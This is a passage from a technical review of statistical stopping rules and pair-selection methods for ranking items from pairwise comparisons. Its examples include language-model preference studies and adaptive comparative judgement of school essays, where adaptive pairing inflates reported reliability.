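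The loss of comparisons was probably uneven. A task whose nearest neighbours in the ranking were mathematics problems would lose far more than a quarter of its comparisons when those problems were removed. The narrower range of utilities may also have contributed. The formula reliably shows that shared data raises agreement, but its exact values hold only under its assumptions.

### The m-stable ranking

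In *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities*, Rizvi and Singh (2026) applied a similar stability rule to a computation whose data never change. They ranked 33 Indian states and union territories on 116 health and development indicators. On each indicator, the state or territory with the better value beats the other, so every pair has 116 results. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a prior under which states and territories with similar incomes tend to have similar merits.

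Rizvi and Singh's software estimates the merits by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a method that draws many plausible sets of merits and averages them. After each draw, it updates the average and the resulting ranking. They call the ranking *m-stable* if it has not changed at all over the last m draws. They made 3 million draws and set m to 1.9 million.

Successive averages overlap even more than successive fits do. The two-millionth draw moves the average by only a two-millionth of the distance between that draw and the current average, so two consecutive rankings almost always agree. Rizvi and Singh make up for this with a very long window. If the ranking is unchanged over 1.9 million draws, the order at draw 1.1 million still holds at draw 3 million, when the run is nearly three times as long. They also note that the merits may keep varying after the order has settled.

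Their rule shows that the computation has run long enough for these data and this prior, but not whether other data or another prior would change the order. Telangana ranks 13th in their main analysis and 23rd when they fit the same comparisons without the prior. Requiring no reversals would also be far too strict as a rule for when to stop collecting comparisons, because with 18 million pairs of tasks, some nearly tied pair would swap places after almost every batch.

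### Comparing fits that share less data

The long window points to a simple improvement, which is to compare the latest fit with the one the researcher had when there were half as many comparisons. In the simple model, if these two fits correlate at D, then two independent runs of the earlier length would correlate at

R = 2D² − 1

A D of 0.99 gives an R of 0.96, whatever the noise level. The later fit, which uses the larger data set, then has a replication correlation of 2R/(1 + R), or 0.98. The coin-flipper's D averages at most √½ = 0.71, however long the run. Because this check is much stricter, the researcher can lower the threshold. A D of 0.96 still gives the later fit a replication correlation of about 0.91.

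If the software keeps its old fits, the researcher can check after any batch by comparing the current fit with the one at half the current total, without waiting for the data to double again. pairwiseLLM instead compares fits a fixed number of comparisons apart, so the share of new data shrinks as the run grows. With s² = 10, ten comparisons per item at the earlier fit and two more per item before the later one, the formula gives a correlation of 0.957, which meets the package's default threshold of 0.95. The run would still continue because the package also requires reliability to reach 0.90.

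More generally, if a share f of the later fit's data is new, the same reasoning gives R = 1 − (1 − D²)/f. This corrects for any amount of overlap, but when f is small, a small error in D produces a much larger error in R. For example, when one new comparison is added to ten, raising D from 0.977 to 0.979 raises R from 0.50 to 0.54, a change about twenty times as large.

*CatPAL* (2026), a study of colours and shapes for charts, shows how hard overlapping fits are to interpret. It collected comparisons in two stages, fitted Bradley–Terry strengths, and computed Kendall's τ between the rankings from the first stage alone and from both stages together. For colours, τ averaged 0.60 across its tasks, meaning that one pair in five changed order on average. *CatPAL* describes this as moderate-to-substantial convergence, but if the two stages were equally large, pure noise would produce a τ of 0.5.

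For shapes, τ was close to zero, and *CatPAL* concluded that the first-stage estimates were too noisy to establish an order. Low agreement is more informative than high agreement here, because the shared data should have pushed τ up. However, it is mainly evidence about the earlier fit. A palette's average strength predicted people's correct answers about as well for shapes (correlations of 0.16 to 0.24) as for colours (0.12 to 0.24).

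Splitting the data removes the overlap without extra queries. The researcher randomly divides the compared pairs into two halves, keeping all answers to the same pair together, then fits each half separately and correlates the results. If the halves correlate at h, the full data set has an expected replication correlation of 2h/(1 + h). In the example with ten comparisons per item, the halves would correlate at 0.33, and the formula gives the correct value, 0.5.

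Each half needs a connected comparison graph, so splitting doesn't work in the first few rounds. The halves are also not fully independent when an algorithm chose the pairs, because answers in one half influenced which pairs ended up in the other.

The cleanest test is to run a second collection with its own random starting pairs, in which the algorithm never uses answers from the first. This doesn't require twice as many comparisons, because a researcher can split the planned number between two parallel collections from the start, stop when their rankings agree well enough, and fit the final utilities to all the answers. The drawback is that each algorithm chooses its pairs with only half the information. If the answers are random, the two collections will pass this test only by luck.

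### Accuracy on the chosen pairs stays near chance

With active learning, held-out accuracy barely changes as new batches arrive, so it doesn't easily solve the problem of shared data, even though it compares the ranking with the model's choices and not with another ranking. Each new batch can serve as a test without extra comparisons, because the software can predict the answers before adding them to the fit.

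Active selection concentrates on near-ties, according to the textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*. Early in a run, the fit gives little indication of which item in a pair the model prefers. Later it gives a good indication, but the selected pairs really are close, so the model's choice is close to 50/50.

To put numbers on this, take a model for which perfect utilities would predict 90% of choices on random pairs, and an algorithm that selects from the closest tenth of pairs. The early fit is one whose replication correlation would be 0.5:

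| | Early fit | Perfect fit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random pairs | 73% | 90% |
| Accuracy on newly chosen pairs | 52% | 58% |
| How often the model picks its own favourite in those pairs | 86% | 58% |

Accuracy on random pairs rises by 17 percentage points, while accuracy on the chosen pairs rises by six. A researcher who watched only the chosen pairs might conclude that the model has no coherent preferences or that the fitting has failed. The last row is more useful, because the algorithm at first selects pairs on which the model turns out to have a clear favourite and later finds true near-ties. If every pair gets several answers, as in *Utility Engineering*, a fall in the number of lopsided results is a sign that the fit is improving.

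A fair test therefore needs pairs that the researcher sets aside at random before collection starts and never uses for fitting or for choosing which pairs to compare. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* held out 5% of all pairs in each domain, between 459 and 701 of them, and let the algorithm choose only from the other 95%. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case.

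Testing a ranking on the pairs not yet asked is less reliable. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026), about 300 participants each compared every pair of the publication venues they had selected. This let the study simulate stopping early by fitting rankings to growing portions of each person's answers, once in the order its pairing algorithm had asked the questions and once in shuffled order. Rankings fitted in the algorithm's order approached the final ranking sooner, as measured by Spearman's ρ, and predicted the unused comparisons better.

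Comparing the two orders by ρ is fair because both partial rankings share the same amount of data with the final one. The shared data still raises both values, which reach 1 when all the data has been used. The prediction test is harder to judge because the two orders leave different pairs unused. If the algorithm selects pairs of close venues first, the easy pairs are left over, and its accuracy will look better than it should. Scoring both orders on one fixed random set of pairs would avoid this.

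### The ceiling on held-out accuracy

Choice noise limits held-out accuracy even for a perfect ranking. If a model picks one task over another 70% of the time, no ranking can predict its choice between them more than 70% of the time. The maximum accuracy on a whole test set is the average of these limits over its pairs.

The ceiling also depends on what counts as a correct prediction. *Utility Engineering* collects twenty answers per pair, and for a 70:30 pair the majority favours the outcome the model chooses more often about 95% of the time. Scoring against the majority therefore removes nearly all the noise, so comparing GPT-4o's 92% under this scoring with Gemma's roughly 87% for task choices doesn't show which model has more orderly preferences.

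Temperature affects the ceiling in the same way. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* collected its choices at temperature 0, where a model gives almost the same answer every time, so sampling noise hardly lowers the ceiling. Many of its outcomes also differed only in how many people or animals would be saved, which makes those pairs easy to compare. Both may help explain its high accuracy.

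A researcher can estimate the ceiling on held-out accuracy by asking each held-out pair twice and measuring q, the share of pairs that get the same answer both times. If the favored option is equally likely to be chosen in every pair, the ceiling is (1 + √(2q − 1))/2. If some pairs are certain and the rest are coin flips, the ceiling is q. All other cases fall between these two, so if q is 80%, the ceiling is between 80% and 89%. A ranking with 75% accuracy can then still improve, while one with 85% accuracy can gain at most four percentage points.

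Held-out accuracy is still a poor guide to when to stop if the order of closely ranked items matters. Two fits that correlate at 0.99 predict different winners for only about 22 of 500 random test pairs. Most of those 22 are near-ties, on which either prediction will be right about half the time. Accuracy can therefore stay level for many rounds while neighbouring items keep swapping places. Detecting these swaps requires a separate test set of close pairs, with enough answers for each pair to show which item the model chooses more often.

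## Stopping when the estimated error is small: rules from sequential statistics

Two successive rankings can agree on nearly every pair because they share the same mistakes. Using an idea from sequential statistics, the theory of when to stop collecting data, the researcher can instead estimate how many pairs the current ranking has in the wrong order and stop when that number is small enough.

We estimate the ordering error from the fitted utilities and their standard errors. In the example with three tasks and thirty choices, B's utility is 0.50 above C's, or 1.40 standard errors. If we treat the error in this gap as normally distributed and assume nothing about the gap beforehand, there is an 8% chance that C's true utility is higher. The chance of a wrong order is 1.5% for A and B and 0.06% for A and C. The three probabilities add up to 0.096, which is the expected number of misordered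 pairs.

### Weighing wrong pairs against further questions

*Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Design for Rank Aggregation* turns this sum into a stopping rule. The loss is the number of misordered pairs in the final ranking (the Kendall distance from the true order) plus a constant c for each comparison. If c is 0.01, one misordered pair adds as much to the loss as 100 comparisons. After each answer, the researcher computes the expected number of misordered pairs and stops once it is no larger than c.

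By this measure of loss, the rule never stops too early, because when it stops, even a comparison that removed all the remaining error would not reduce the loss. But the rule can stop too late, because one comparison rarely removes all the error.

To avoid computing the exact probabilities, the paper uses likelihood ratios. For B and C, the software fits the utilities twice, once with no constraint and once with C's utility constrained to be at least B's. The constraint lowers the log-likelihood by 1.02, so the paper uses e^−1.02 = 0.36 in place of the probability that the order is wrong.

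| Pair | Gap in standard errors | Chance that the order is wrong | Likelihood-ratio substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 1.40 | 8.0% | 0.36 |
| A and B | 2.17 | 1.5% | 0.08 |
| A and C | 3.22 | 0.06% | 0.002 |
| Sum | | 0.096 | 0.44 |

The substitute is several times too large here, so it makes the rule more cautious. With c = 0.1, the rule based on probabilities would stop after these thirty choices, while the rule based on likelihood ratios would continue. As evidence accumulates, both quantities shrink at the same exponential rate, which is enough for the paper's proof.

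The proof shows that the method is *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that the ratio of its expected loss to the lowest possible expected loss approaches 1 as c approaches zero. For small c, the number of comparisons is about ln(1/c) divided by the rate at which the best mix of pairs produces evidence against the most plausible wrong ranking. Each tenfold increase in the weight on errors therefore adds roughly the same number of comparisons.

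This result doesn't show how well the method works at any particular value of c. In the paper's simulations with three items, the ratio moved towards 1 as c fell from 2⁻⁵ to 2⁻⁷⁵, but at 2⁻⁷⁵ one misordered pair counts the same as 4 × 10²² comparisons. In a second set of simulations, with three and four items, the method misordered fewer pairs than two methods that stopped after a fixed number of comparisons. Those methods also chose their pairs differently, so the stopping rule alone may not explain the gain.

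The theory also excludes near-ties. In the simulations, the items' scores differed by at least 0.4 or 0.2. Among 500 outcomes with normally distributed utilities (standard deviation 1, and a variance of 1 for each difference), neighbours in the middle of the list are about 0.005 apart. Settling the order of two such neighbours at c = 0.001 would take about 860,000 answers about that pair, so the original rule would practically never stop on a list of this length.

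### A version for long lists

A researcher with hundreds of items can instead limit the expected *share* of misordered pairs. In the simple model used above for successive fits, utilities have variance V and estimates based on m comparisons per item have error variance s²/m. The expected share of misordered pairs is then

arctan( √(s²/(mV)) ) / π

| Noise in one comparison | Comparisons per item until successive fits correlate at 0.99 | Comparisons per item until 5% of pairs are misordered |
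|---|---|---|
| s² = 1, V = 1 | 12 | 40 |
| s² = 10, V = 1 | 28 | 400 |
| Coin flips, V = 0 | 102 | never |

The noisier model needs ten times as many comparisons as the less noisy one to reach the same accuracy. The error rule collects that many, but the stability rule collects only a little more than twice as many as it does for the less noisy model.

The marginal benefit of another comparison can also be used to decide when to stop. With 500 items, s² = 1 and 40 comparisons per item, about 6,200 pairs are still misordered, and each further comparison corrects 0.3 of a pair on average. A researcher willing to make up to three comparisons to correct one pair could stop about there. The original rule would continue until the expected number of misordered pairs fell to c.

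The accuracy of these estimates depends on the prior. With s² = 10 and ten comparisons per item, 25% of pairs are misordered. A calculation that uses the true variance of the utilities gives this figure, but one with a flat prior gives 20%, because it treats large estimated gaps as real when many of them are partly noise. If the choices are coin flips, the flat prior gives 25% however long the run lasts, even though there is no order to find. This is still above the 5% threshold, so the rule doesn't stop.

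With the normal approximation, the computation is manageable even for 6,000 tasks. Once per batch, the software can invert one large matrix to get the standard errors and then evaluate 18 million pair probabilities. pairwiseLLM's reliability condition also limits estimated error. In the simple model, its default of 0.90 corresponds to about 10% of pairs in the wrong order.

### Sampling whole rankings

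For short lists, a Bayesian sorter can avoid the normal approximation. In one such tool, the user compares two items at a time, and the tool uses Thurstone's model with a standard normal prior on each utility. After each answer, it multiplies the prior by the probability of that answer. The result is a *unified skew-normal* distribution, from which software can draw exact samples.

Each sample is a complete set of utilities, so it gives a complete ranking. If the reported ranking puts B above C, but C outranks B in 80 of 1,000 samples, the chance that the reported order is wrong is about 8%. The same samples show how often A comes first or how much D's rank varies. We can also estimate the expected number of misordered pairs by counting the pairs that each sampled ranking orders differently from the reported one and averaging over the samples, so we don't need likelihood ratios as a substitute.

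The tool lets the user decide when to stop, and the user can continue until the samples differ little. It looks for the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict, using an unproven shortcut that works well in practice. One sample takes a few milliseconds to compute with up to about 100 comparisons and around 50 milliseconds with 200. That is fast enough for a few dozen items, but not for a run with 75,000 comparisons.

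### Finding the top k items

Many studies report only a model's favourite tasks. To identify the ten favourites among 500, the researcher needs to separate the top ten from the other 490, but doesn't need to know the order within either group. Of the 124,750 possible pairs, only the 4,900 with one task from each group matter.

*Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* tests each of these boundary pairs with a likelihood ratio. For an item i inside the estimated top k and an item j outside it, the statistic is

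Z(i, j) = ℓ(best fit) − ℓ(best fit in which j is at least as high as i)

A large value means the answers would be much less probable if j belonged above i. The method stops when the smallest Z exceeds a threshold. The probability that it returns the wrong set is then at most δ, which the researcher chooses. This bound holds for any true utilities within a stated range, provided the kth and (k+1)th items are not exactly tied.

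The threshold must allow for repeated checking. A researcher who checks an ordinary 95% interval after every comparison and stops at the first clear difference will find a false difference far more than 5% of the time. The threshold is therefore higher than ln(1/δ), the term that comes from the error limit. It also includes a term proportional to the sum of the squared utilities and another that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

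The guarantee is valid, but with many items these two terms dominate the threshold and make it very conservative. For example, with 100 items spaced 0.1 apart on the Bradley–Terry scale and 100,000 comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the threshold is at least 460 however the researcher sets its one free parameter. The 1% error limit accounts for only 4.6 of that.

In the paper's simulations with δ = 0.01, the method returned the correct set in every run. When the utilities were evenly spaced, it stopped almost as early as a version that knew the best mix of pairs in advance, so its choice of pairs was close to ideal. But it needed more comparisons as the list grew, while an older method that eliminates items step by step did not. *Optimal Top-k Identification* identifies the threshold as the method's main weakness.

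Any such rule needs many comparisons to resolve a near-tie at the boundary. In the simulations with random utilities, the researchers discarded draws in which the kth and the next item were less than 0.02 apart. For a model's ten favourite tasks, it may be more practical to report a clear top eight and four tasks tied for the last two places.

### Finding an acceptable best item

When the goal is to choose one option, the researcher can accept one that is almost as good as the best. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* uses this idea in its protocol. People answer with ratios, such as "three times as good", and judge each pair once. The protocol starts with n comparisons that connect all n options. It then repeatedly pairs the current leader with the highest-ranked option it has not yet been compared with, and updates the ranking after each answer.

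For each rival, the software computes the probability that choosing the leader would mean a loss of more than 5% relative to that rival. The sum of these probabilities is an upper bound on the total risk. The protocol stops when this bound is at most 10%, or after 2n additional questions.

In simulations with 11 and 15 options, the protocol saved 11–36% of the additional questions, or 8–24% of all questions. The bound stopped 28–70% of the runs, and the rest reached the cap without meeting the risk criterion. Of the runs that the bound stopped, at most 9.5% had a loss above 5%, just within the intended 10%.

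This calibration depends on the noise assumption. When the software started from an expected noise level half as large, the rate of excessive losses in the noisiest scenarios rose to 17.1–17.7%. The paper also compared the protocol with asking a fixed number of questions, equal to or slightly above the protocol's average. With the recommended settings, the protocol found the best option significantly more often in only one of six scenarios, and never significantly less often. Its advantage is therefore mostly that it reports a risk along with its answer.

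The simpler rule, stopping once the leader has won every direct comparison, usually picks the same winner as the full set of comparisons. But the full set is noisy too, and its winner was the truly best option in only 67.5–91.4% of runs. The rule's mathematical certificate also requires very consistent answers. With 11 options, even a leader that people rate nine times as good as each rival qualifies only if their answers are about three times as consistent as the usual standard requires.

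To use the protocol on a language model's choices, a researcher would have to change the tolerance, because "5% worse" has no meaning for utilities with an arbitrary zero point, as Thurstonian utilities have. A tolerance based on choice probabilities would work, for instance that the model would choose a rival over the leader at most 55% of the time. If the difference between the two options' utilities has a variance of 1, this corresponds to a gap of 0.13 between their mean utilities.

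### The same pair again or a new one

If each outcome has one utility and the answers are independent, new pairs are usually better than repeated ones for estimating a whole ranking. Suppose a new outcome gets twenty answers against evenly matched opponents whose utilities each have a standard error of 0.3. If all twenty answers are against a single opponent, the new outcome's utility has a standard error of 0.41, because that opponent's error carries over in full. With one answer against each of twenty opponents, the standard error is 0.29.

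Asking about the same pair again is better when that pair decides the result. In the three-task example, the choices so far contain 7.8 units of information about the gap between B and C. Another choice between B and C adds 0.58, while one between A and C adds 0.12 and one between A and B adds 0.07. Repeating a question can only help if the answer can vary, and at temperature 0 a model will mostly give the same answer again.

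*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) gives a different reason for repeating comparisons. It studies rankings by average utility when preferences differ between contexts, where a context is a combination of a user and a task. For a language model's own preferences, the contexts could be different wordings, languages or personas.

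Suppose that X is one unit above Y on the Bradley–Terry scale in 70% of contexts, and Y is three units above X in the other 30%. Y is then 0.2 units higher on average. But X wins 73% of the choices in the first group and 5% in the second, or 52.6% overall. With one choice per context, X therefore comes out ahead, and adding more contexts makes the researcher more certain of the wrong order. This happens because the choice formula is curved. A win rate cannot exceed 100%, so strong preferences affect it less than in proportion to their size.

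Repeated choices within a context show how strong the preference is there. One of Aiyer and Shao's methods gives an item with W wins in d choices the score H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. Unlike the plain maximum likelihood estimate, this score stays finite when an item wins every time. In the example, Y ranks first by average score once each context has at least eight choices.

Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility. Averaging estimates that are confined to the possible range can require a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ². Another of their methods draws the number of repeats at random for each context, so that most contexts get one or two and a few get many. In one set of simulations, this method averaged between 1 and 2.24 choices per context.

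*Utility Engineering* collects twenty answers per pair, all with the same wording. This measures the strength of the preference under that wording well, but not how much that strength varies between wordings. A researcher who wants the average over wordings would get a better estimate from several wordings with a few repeats of each.

### Choosing pairs by their uncertainty

The algorithm in *Utility Engineering* looks for close pairs whose items have had few comparisons. *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* (Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2024) replaces these two conditions with a single score. Its method, GURO, multiplies the standard error of the gap by the slope of the choice curve at that gap. The curve is steepest at near-ties, so the score is high for pairs that are both close and poorly measured.

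The product is roughly the uncertainty in the predicted choice share. For the three tasks, using the normal curve, it is 13 percentage points for B and C, 11 for A and B, and 7 for A and C. GURO would select B and C for the next comparison.

Bergström and colleagues also use features of the items, such as a numerical summary of an image or a text. Each comparison then helps estimate the scores of items with similar features, and the fit can rank items that nobody has compared. In a simulation with 200 chest X-rays ordered by age, GURO reached a lower error than the other methods within 2,000 comparisons. BALD, a popular method that favours the comparisons expected to be most informative about the model's parameters, reduced the error about as fast at first but then levelled off, probably because it avoids pairs on which judges disagree. Such pairs often need several answers.

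On three sets of human judgments, with 100 to 6,072 items, GURO was never worse than the alternatives, though its lead was sometimes small. The features often mattered more than the choice of pairs. Fits using features alone improved quickly and then stopped, while fits that added a parameter for each item kept improving. The methods could only pick from existing judgments, which may have hidden some of the differences between the methods.

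Features could help when there are thousands of tasks, but they would be risky in a project like that of Gilg and colleagues. If the features came from the model's own activations, the utilities would partly be a weighted sum of those activations by construction. A probe trained to predict the utilities from the activations would then look better than it is.

Bergström and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability that the ordering error exceeds a given level. They use it to choose pairs within a fixed budget, not to decide when to stop. The bound would be hard to use as a stopping rule because it depends on how close the true preferences are to 50/50, which the researcher doesn't know. Scoring every pair also takes time proportional to n² for n items, although the software can score a random sample of pairs instead.

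### Sorting the list again and again

A sorting algorithm is a much simpler way to pick pairs. *Just Sort It!* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2017) uses Quicksort, which picks a random item as a pivot, compares all the other items with it, and splits them into those that won and those that lost. It then repeats this on each part until the whole list is in order. With reliable answers, this takes about 2n ln n comparisons for n items, which is about 6,200 for 500 items and 104,000 for 6,000.

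Wrong answers misplace some items, but Maystre and Grossglauser prove that the largest displacement grows only with the logarithm of the number of items if neighbouring items are, on average, equally far apart throughout the list. To improve the ranking, they sort the list several times and fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the answers together. On three data sets, this was much more accurate than choosing pairs at random. It was also as accurate as the best active learning methods, took a tiny fraction of their computing time and had no settings to tune.

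Repeated sorting also helps in deciding when to stop. Each sort chooses its pairs using only its own answers and random pivots, so different sorts are independent. A researcher can fit one ranking to the odd-numbered sorts and another to the even-numbered ones, and the correlation between them is a replication correlation that needs no extra questions. The 180,000 answers that *Utility Engineering* collected per model would be enough for about 29 sorts of its 500 outcomes.

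### When a stability rule is good enough

A researcher who uses an error rule has to specify what the ranking is for, because a full order, a top ten and a single favourite need different statistics. A run long enough for one purpose may be too short for another. If a study will use the utilities in several ways, the run should continue until the estimates are accurate enough for the most demanding one.

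The noise model is a bigger concern, because every probability in this section assumes that the answers are independent and follow the fitted curve. Twenty answers to the same wording may all be shifted by that wording, and the formula then treats one shared error as twenty independent ones. In the worst case, the standard errors are too small by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Checking whether two independent collections agree doesn't depend on the assumed noise level, but it can't detect a distortion that affects both.

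A stability rule is a fair substitute for a rule based on estimated error when the researcher compares the current fit with one from half as many comparisons, the model's choices are fairly consistent, and the study uses only the broad order of the utilities. Such studies include those that average utilities by topic, where random errors in single tasks largely cancel out, and those that train a probe on thousands of tasks.

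A stability rule isn't a fair substitute for a rule based on estimated error when the result names particular items or the choices are very noisy. If a study reports that one task is a model's favourite, it should also give the probability that another task ranks higher. The researcher can compute this from the final fit, even if they used a stability rule to decide when to stop collecting comparisons.

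## Adaptive comparative judgement in schools: reliability that adaptive pairing can inflate

A rule that stops when the estimated error is small depends on how far apart the fitted utilities are, because it treats a wide gap as certain. School examiners found that choosing closely matched pairs can artificially widen those gaps. In *comparative judgement*, examiners read two students' essays at a time and decide which is better. Software fits a Bradley–Terry model to their decisions, and each essay's utility is its estimated quality. Alastair Pollitt, a British assessment researcher, introduced the method to education and in 2004 proposed that it replace marking.

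The method requires many judgements. *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm* (Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, 2022) cites a meta-analysis in which it took at least 14 comparisons per essay to reach a reliability of 0.70, considered acceptable, and 37 to reach 0.90, considered high. For 200 students, 37 comparisons per essay means 3,700 judgements, since each judgement compares two essays.

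Pollitt therefore developed *adaptive comparative judgement*. Hamilton and Tawn (2024) explain in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* that the first four rounds work like a Swiss chess tournament. The first round pairs essays at random, and the next three match essays with the same or nearly the same number of wins. From then on, the software estimates every essay's quality from the judgements so far and pairs essays with similar estimates. Barber, a practitioner, gives 9 to 12 rounds as typical in *Five go marking an exam question*.

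In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 judges compare 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97. Barber quotes reliabilities above 0.93, against 0.6 to 0.7 for ordinary marking.

### Scale separation reliability

These values are all *scale separation reliability* (SSR), a statistic that researchers borrowed from Rasch models, which relate students' ability to the difficulty of exam questions:

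SSR = G² / (1 + G²)

G is the standard deviation of the essays' true qualities divided by the typical error of the estimates. If the qualities have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the typical error is 0.75, G is 2 and SSR is 0.80. Nobody can observe the true qualities, so the software takes the variance of the estimates (SD²), subtracts the mean squared standard error (MSE), and treats the remainder as true variance. The formula then becomes

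SSR = 1 − MSE / SD²

The result is meant to be the share of variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between essays. If the errors are random and the standard errors are right, it also equals the replication correlation.

Organisers use the reliability figure to decide when to stop. *Adaptivity*, a page from RM Compare, which sells comparative judgement software, says they can end a session once it reaches the reliability they want. Its example session is at 0.86 after 12 rounds.

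Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, checked scale separation reliability (SSR) against the agreement between judges. They split each of 26 groups of judges in half in up to 1,000 ways and fitted the halves separately. The correlation between the halves was close enough to the whole group's SSR that they called SSR a good measure of split-half reliability. But they counted differences of up to 0.3 as small, which is lenient when the disputed values lie between 0.7 and 0.97.

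### High reliability from random judgements

In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) simulated adaptive sessions, including some with random judgements. Even the random judgements could produce an SSR above 0.8.

The correct SSR for such data is zero. If every judgement is a coin flip, there are no quality differences to find, and the estimates should vary only as much as their standard errors imply. An SSR of 0.8 means they vary about 2.2 (√5) times as much. In *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, RM Compare accepts the result and attributes the "spurious separation" to aggressive adaptivity combined with very few comparisons per essay.

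### How early luck stretches the scale

Suppose four essays, A, B, C and D, are equally good. In the first round, A beats B and C beats D by chance. An adaptive scheme then pairs the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other, so after the second round one essay must have two wins and another must have two losses.

Suppose the organiser had instead fixed both rounds in advance, with A against C and B against D in the second. The four results would then form a circle one time in eight, for example if A beat B, B beat D, D beat C, and C beat A. A circle leaves all four essays tied, but it can't occur when winners meet winners. If each win counts as the same observed gap, the variance of the least-squares estimates is on average 30% larger after two adaptive rounds than after two fixed ones, even though the essays are equally good in both cases.

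Later rounds rarely correct the error. Suppose A goes on to win half of its remaining comparisons, as an average essay should. If its opponents came from the whole list, that record would pull its estimate back towards the middle. But adaptive pairing matches A with other early winners, whose estimates are also high, so the same record keeps A near the top. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer likewise argue that the algorithm relies on early estimates based on very little data, and that its choice of pairs then makes contradictory evidence less likely.

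Adaptive pairing can inflate reliability even when essays differ in quality. Hamilton and Tawn note that when two strong essays of similar quality are compared, one has to win, and its estimate jumps because it beat a strong opponent. Enough further judgements between the two would correct the jump, but a dozen judgements per essay are too few.

The fitting software can't correct the problem by itself. The probability of everything that happened in a session is a product of two parts:

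P(session) = P(results, given the pairs) × P(pairs, given earlier results)

The second part doesn't depend on the true qualities, because the algorithm sees only the results. It therefore doesn't change which estimates maximise the likelihood, and the same judgements give the same estimates however the pairs were chosen. But adaptive pairing makes the sets of judgements that lead to extreme estimates more likely. Similarly, if you toss a fair coin until the first head, the share of heads will average 0.69, although it would average 0.5 if you fixed the number of tosses in advance.

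The usual standard errors are also calculated as if the pairs had been fixed in advance. They don't include the extra spread, so the SSR formula counts it as true variance.

### 150 essays judged in two ways

Pollitt objected that the simulations did not represent real judging. His own simulations took their spread of quality from earlier adaptive sessions. This made his argument circular, because Bramley had criticised such sessions for exaggerating the spread.

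Bramley and his colleague Sylvia Vitello then collected real judgements on 150 essays from the 2014 GCSE in English, an exam that students in England take at 16. According to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, the essays were diary entries or blog posts of about 500 words. One panel of examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs, and a separate panel judged random pairs. The adaptive panel also judged almost every possible pair from a subset of 20 essays, so that no algorithm influenced those pairings.

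| | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All judgements combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Judgements per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 | 31.3 |
| Standard deviation of the estimates | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Reliability (SSR) | 0.97 | 0.72 | below 0.97 |

The adaptive estimates were three times as spread out as those from all the judgements combined. Combining the judgements more than doubled the number per essay, which should have raised reliability, but reliability fell.

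Bramley and Vitello used the 20 fully compared essays to measure how much adaptive pairing had stretched the scale. Correcting for it lowered the adaptive reliability from 0.97 to 0.84, which corresponds to shrinking the scale by a factor of about 2.3 if the standard errors stay the same. The conference version, Vitello and Bramley's *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (2017), gave a corrected reliability of 0.82, and 0.70 for the random pairs.

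The corrected value of 0.84 is still higher than 0.72. Random pairing would need about twice as many judgements to achieve such a gain, so adaptive pairing may have saved work. But the two panels consisted of different people, and a more consistent panel could have produced the same gain. The scale from random pairs also correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks for the same essays and for another essay by each student. This suggests that the adaptive scale was no more accurate, despite its much higher reported reliability.

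Stretching every gap between estimates by the same factor does not change the ranking, so the inflation matters most when schools use the estimates as scores. It also matters for rankings if organisers stop judging because the SSR is high.

### Less adaptive pairing, or better estimates

In response, Digital Assess, a platform built around Pollitt's method, made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking gave up its work on an adaptive scheme. Hamilton and Tawn consider this inefficient, because close pairs provide more information per judgement. They propose correcting the estimates instead.

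They refitted the GCSE data with several penalties, which pull extreme estimates towards the middle. The figures are the standard deviations of the estimates:

| Fitting method | Adaptive | Random | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | not finite | 1.52 |
| Penalty based on an essay's share of wins | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| 0.3 extra wins and losses per essay | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 extra wins and losses per essay | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

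The most common penalty in this field is based on the share of wins, and it does little for adaptive data. It doesn't change the estimate for an essay that has won exactly half of its comparisons, and adaptive pairing brings most essays close to half, including those at the top. The penalty in the last two rows adds fractional wins and losses, spread evenly over all possible opponents. An extra loss to a weak essay counts strongly against a very high estimate, so this penalty acts where the stretch is greatest. Its strength is hard to set because a value of 0.5 works well for the adaptive data but compresses the random data too much.

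Hamilton and Tawn's preferred remedy needs less tuning. They treat the fitted estimates as true, simulate 40 new sessions with the same pairing algorithm, and fit the model to each. The average difference between the simulated and original estimates measures how much the procedure exaggerates, and they subtract this difference from the original estimates. In simulations with 100 essays and 20 rounds of Swiss pairing, this removed nearly all the bias. They could not try it on the GCSE essays because details of the pairing algorithm used for them were not available.

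Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer instead compare new essays only with a *reference set* of essays whose quality estimates were fixed in an earlier session. This copies adaptive testing, where the difficulty of each question is known before the student sees it. If a new essay wins by luck, it is next compared with a stronger reference essay whose estimate can't change, so a loss lowers the new essay's estimate.

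Anchoring was tested on economics essays by removing 20 from a scale of 160 and placing them again. The standard deviation of their estimates was 2.15 in the original session. It was 2.23 to 2.27 when they were placed again using a reference set with a reliability of 0.91, and 3.03 to 3.40 using one with a reliability of 0.50. Anchoring therefore works only if the anchors are accurate, which requires collecting judgements on them first. The set with a reliability of 0.91 took 30 comparisons per essay.

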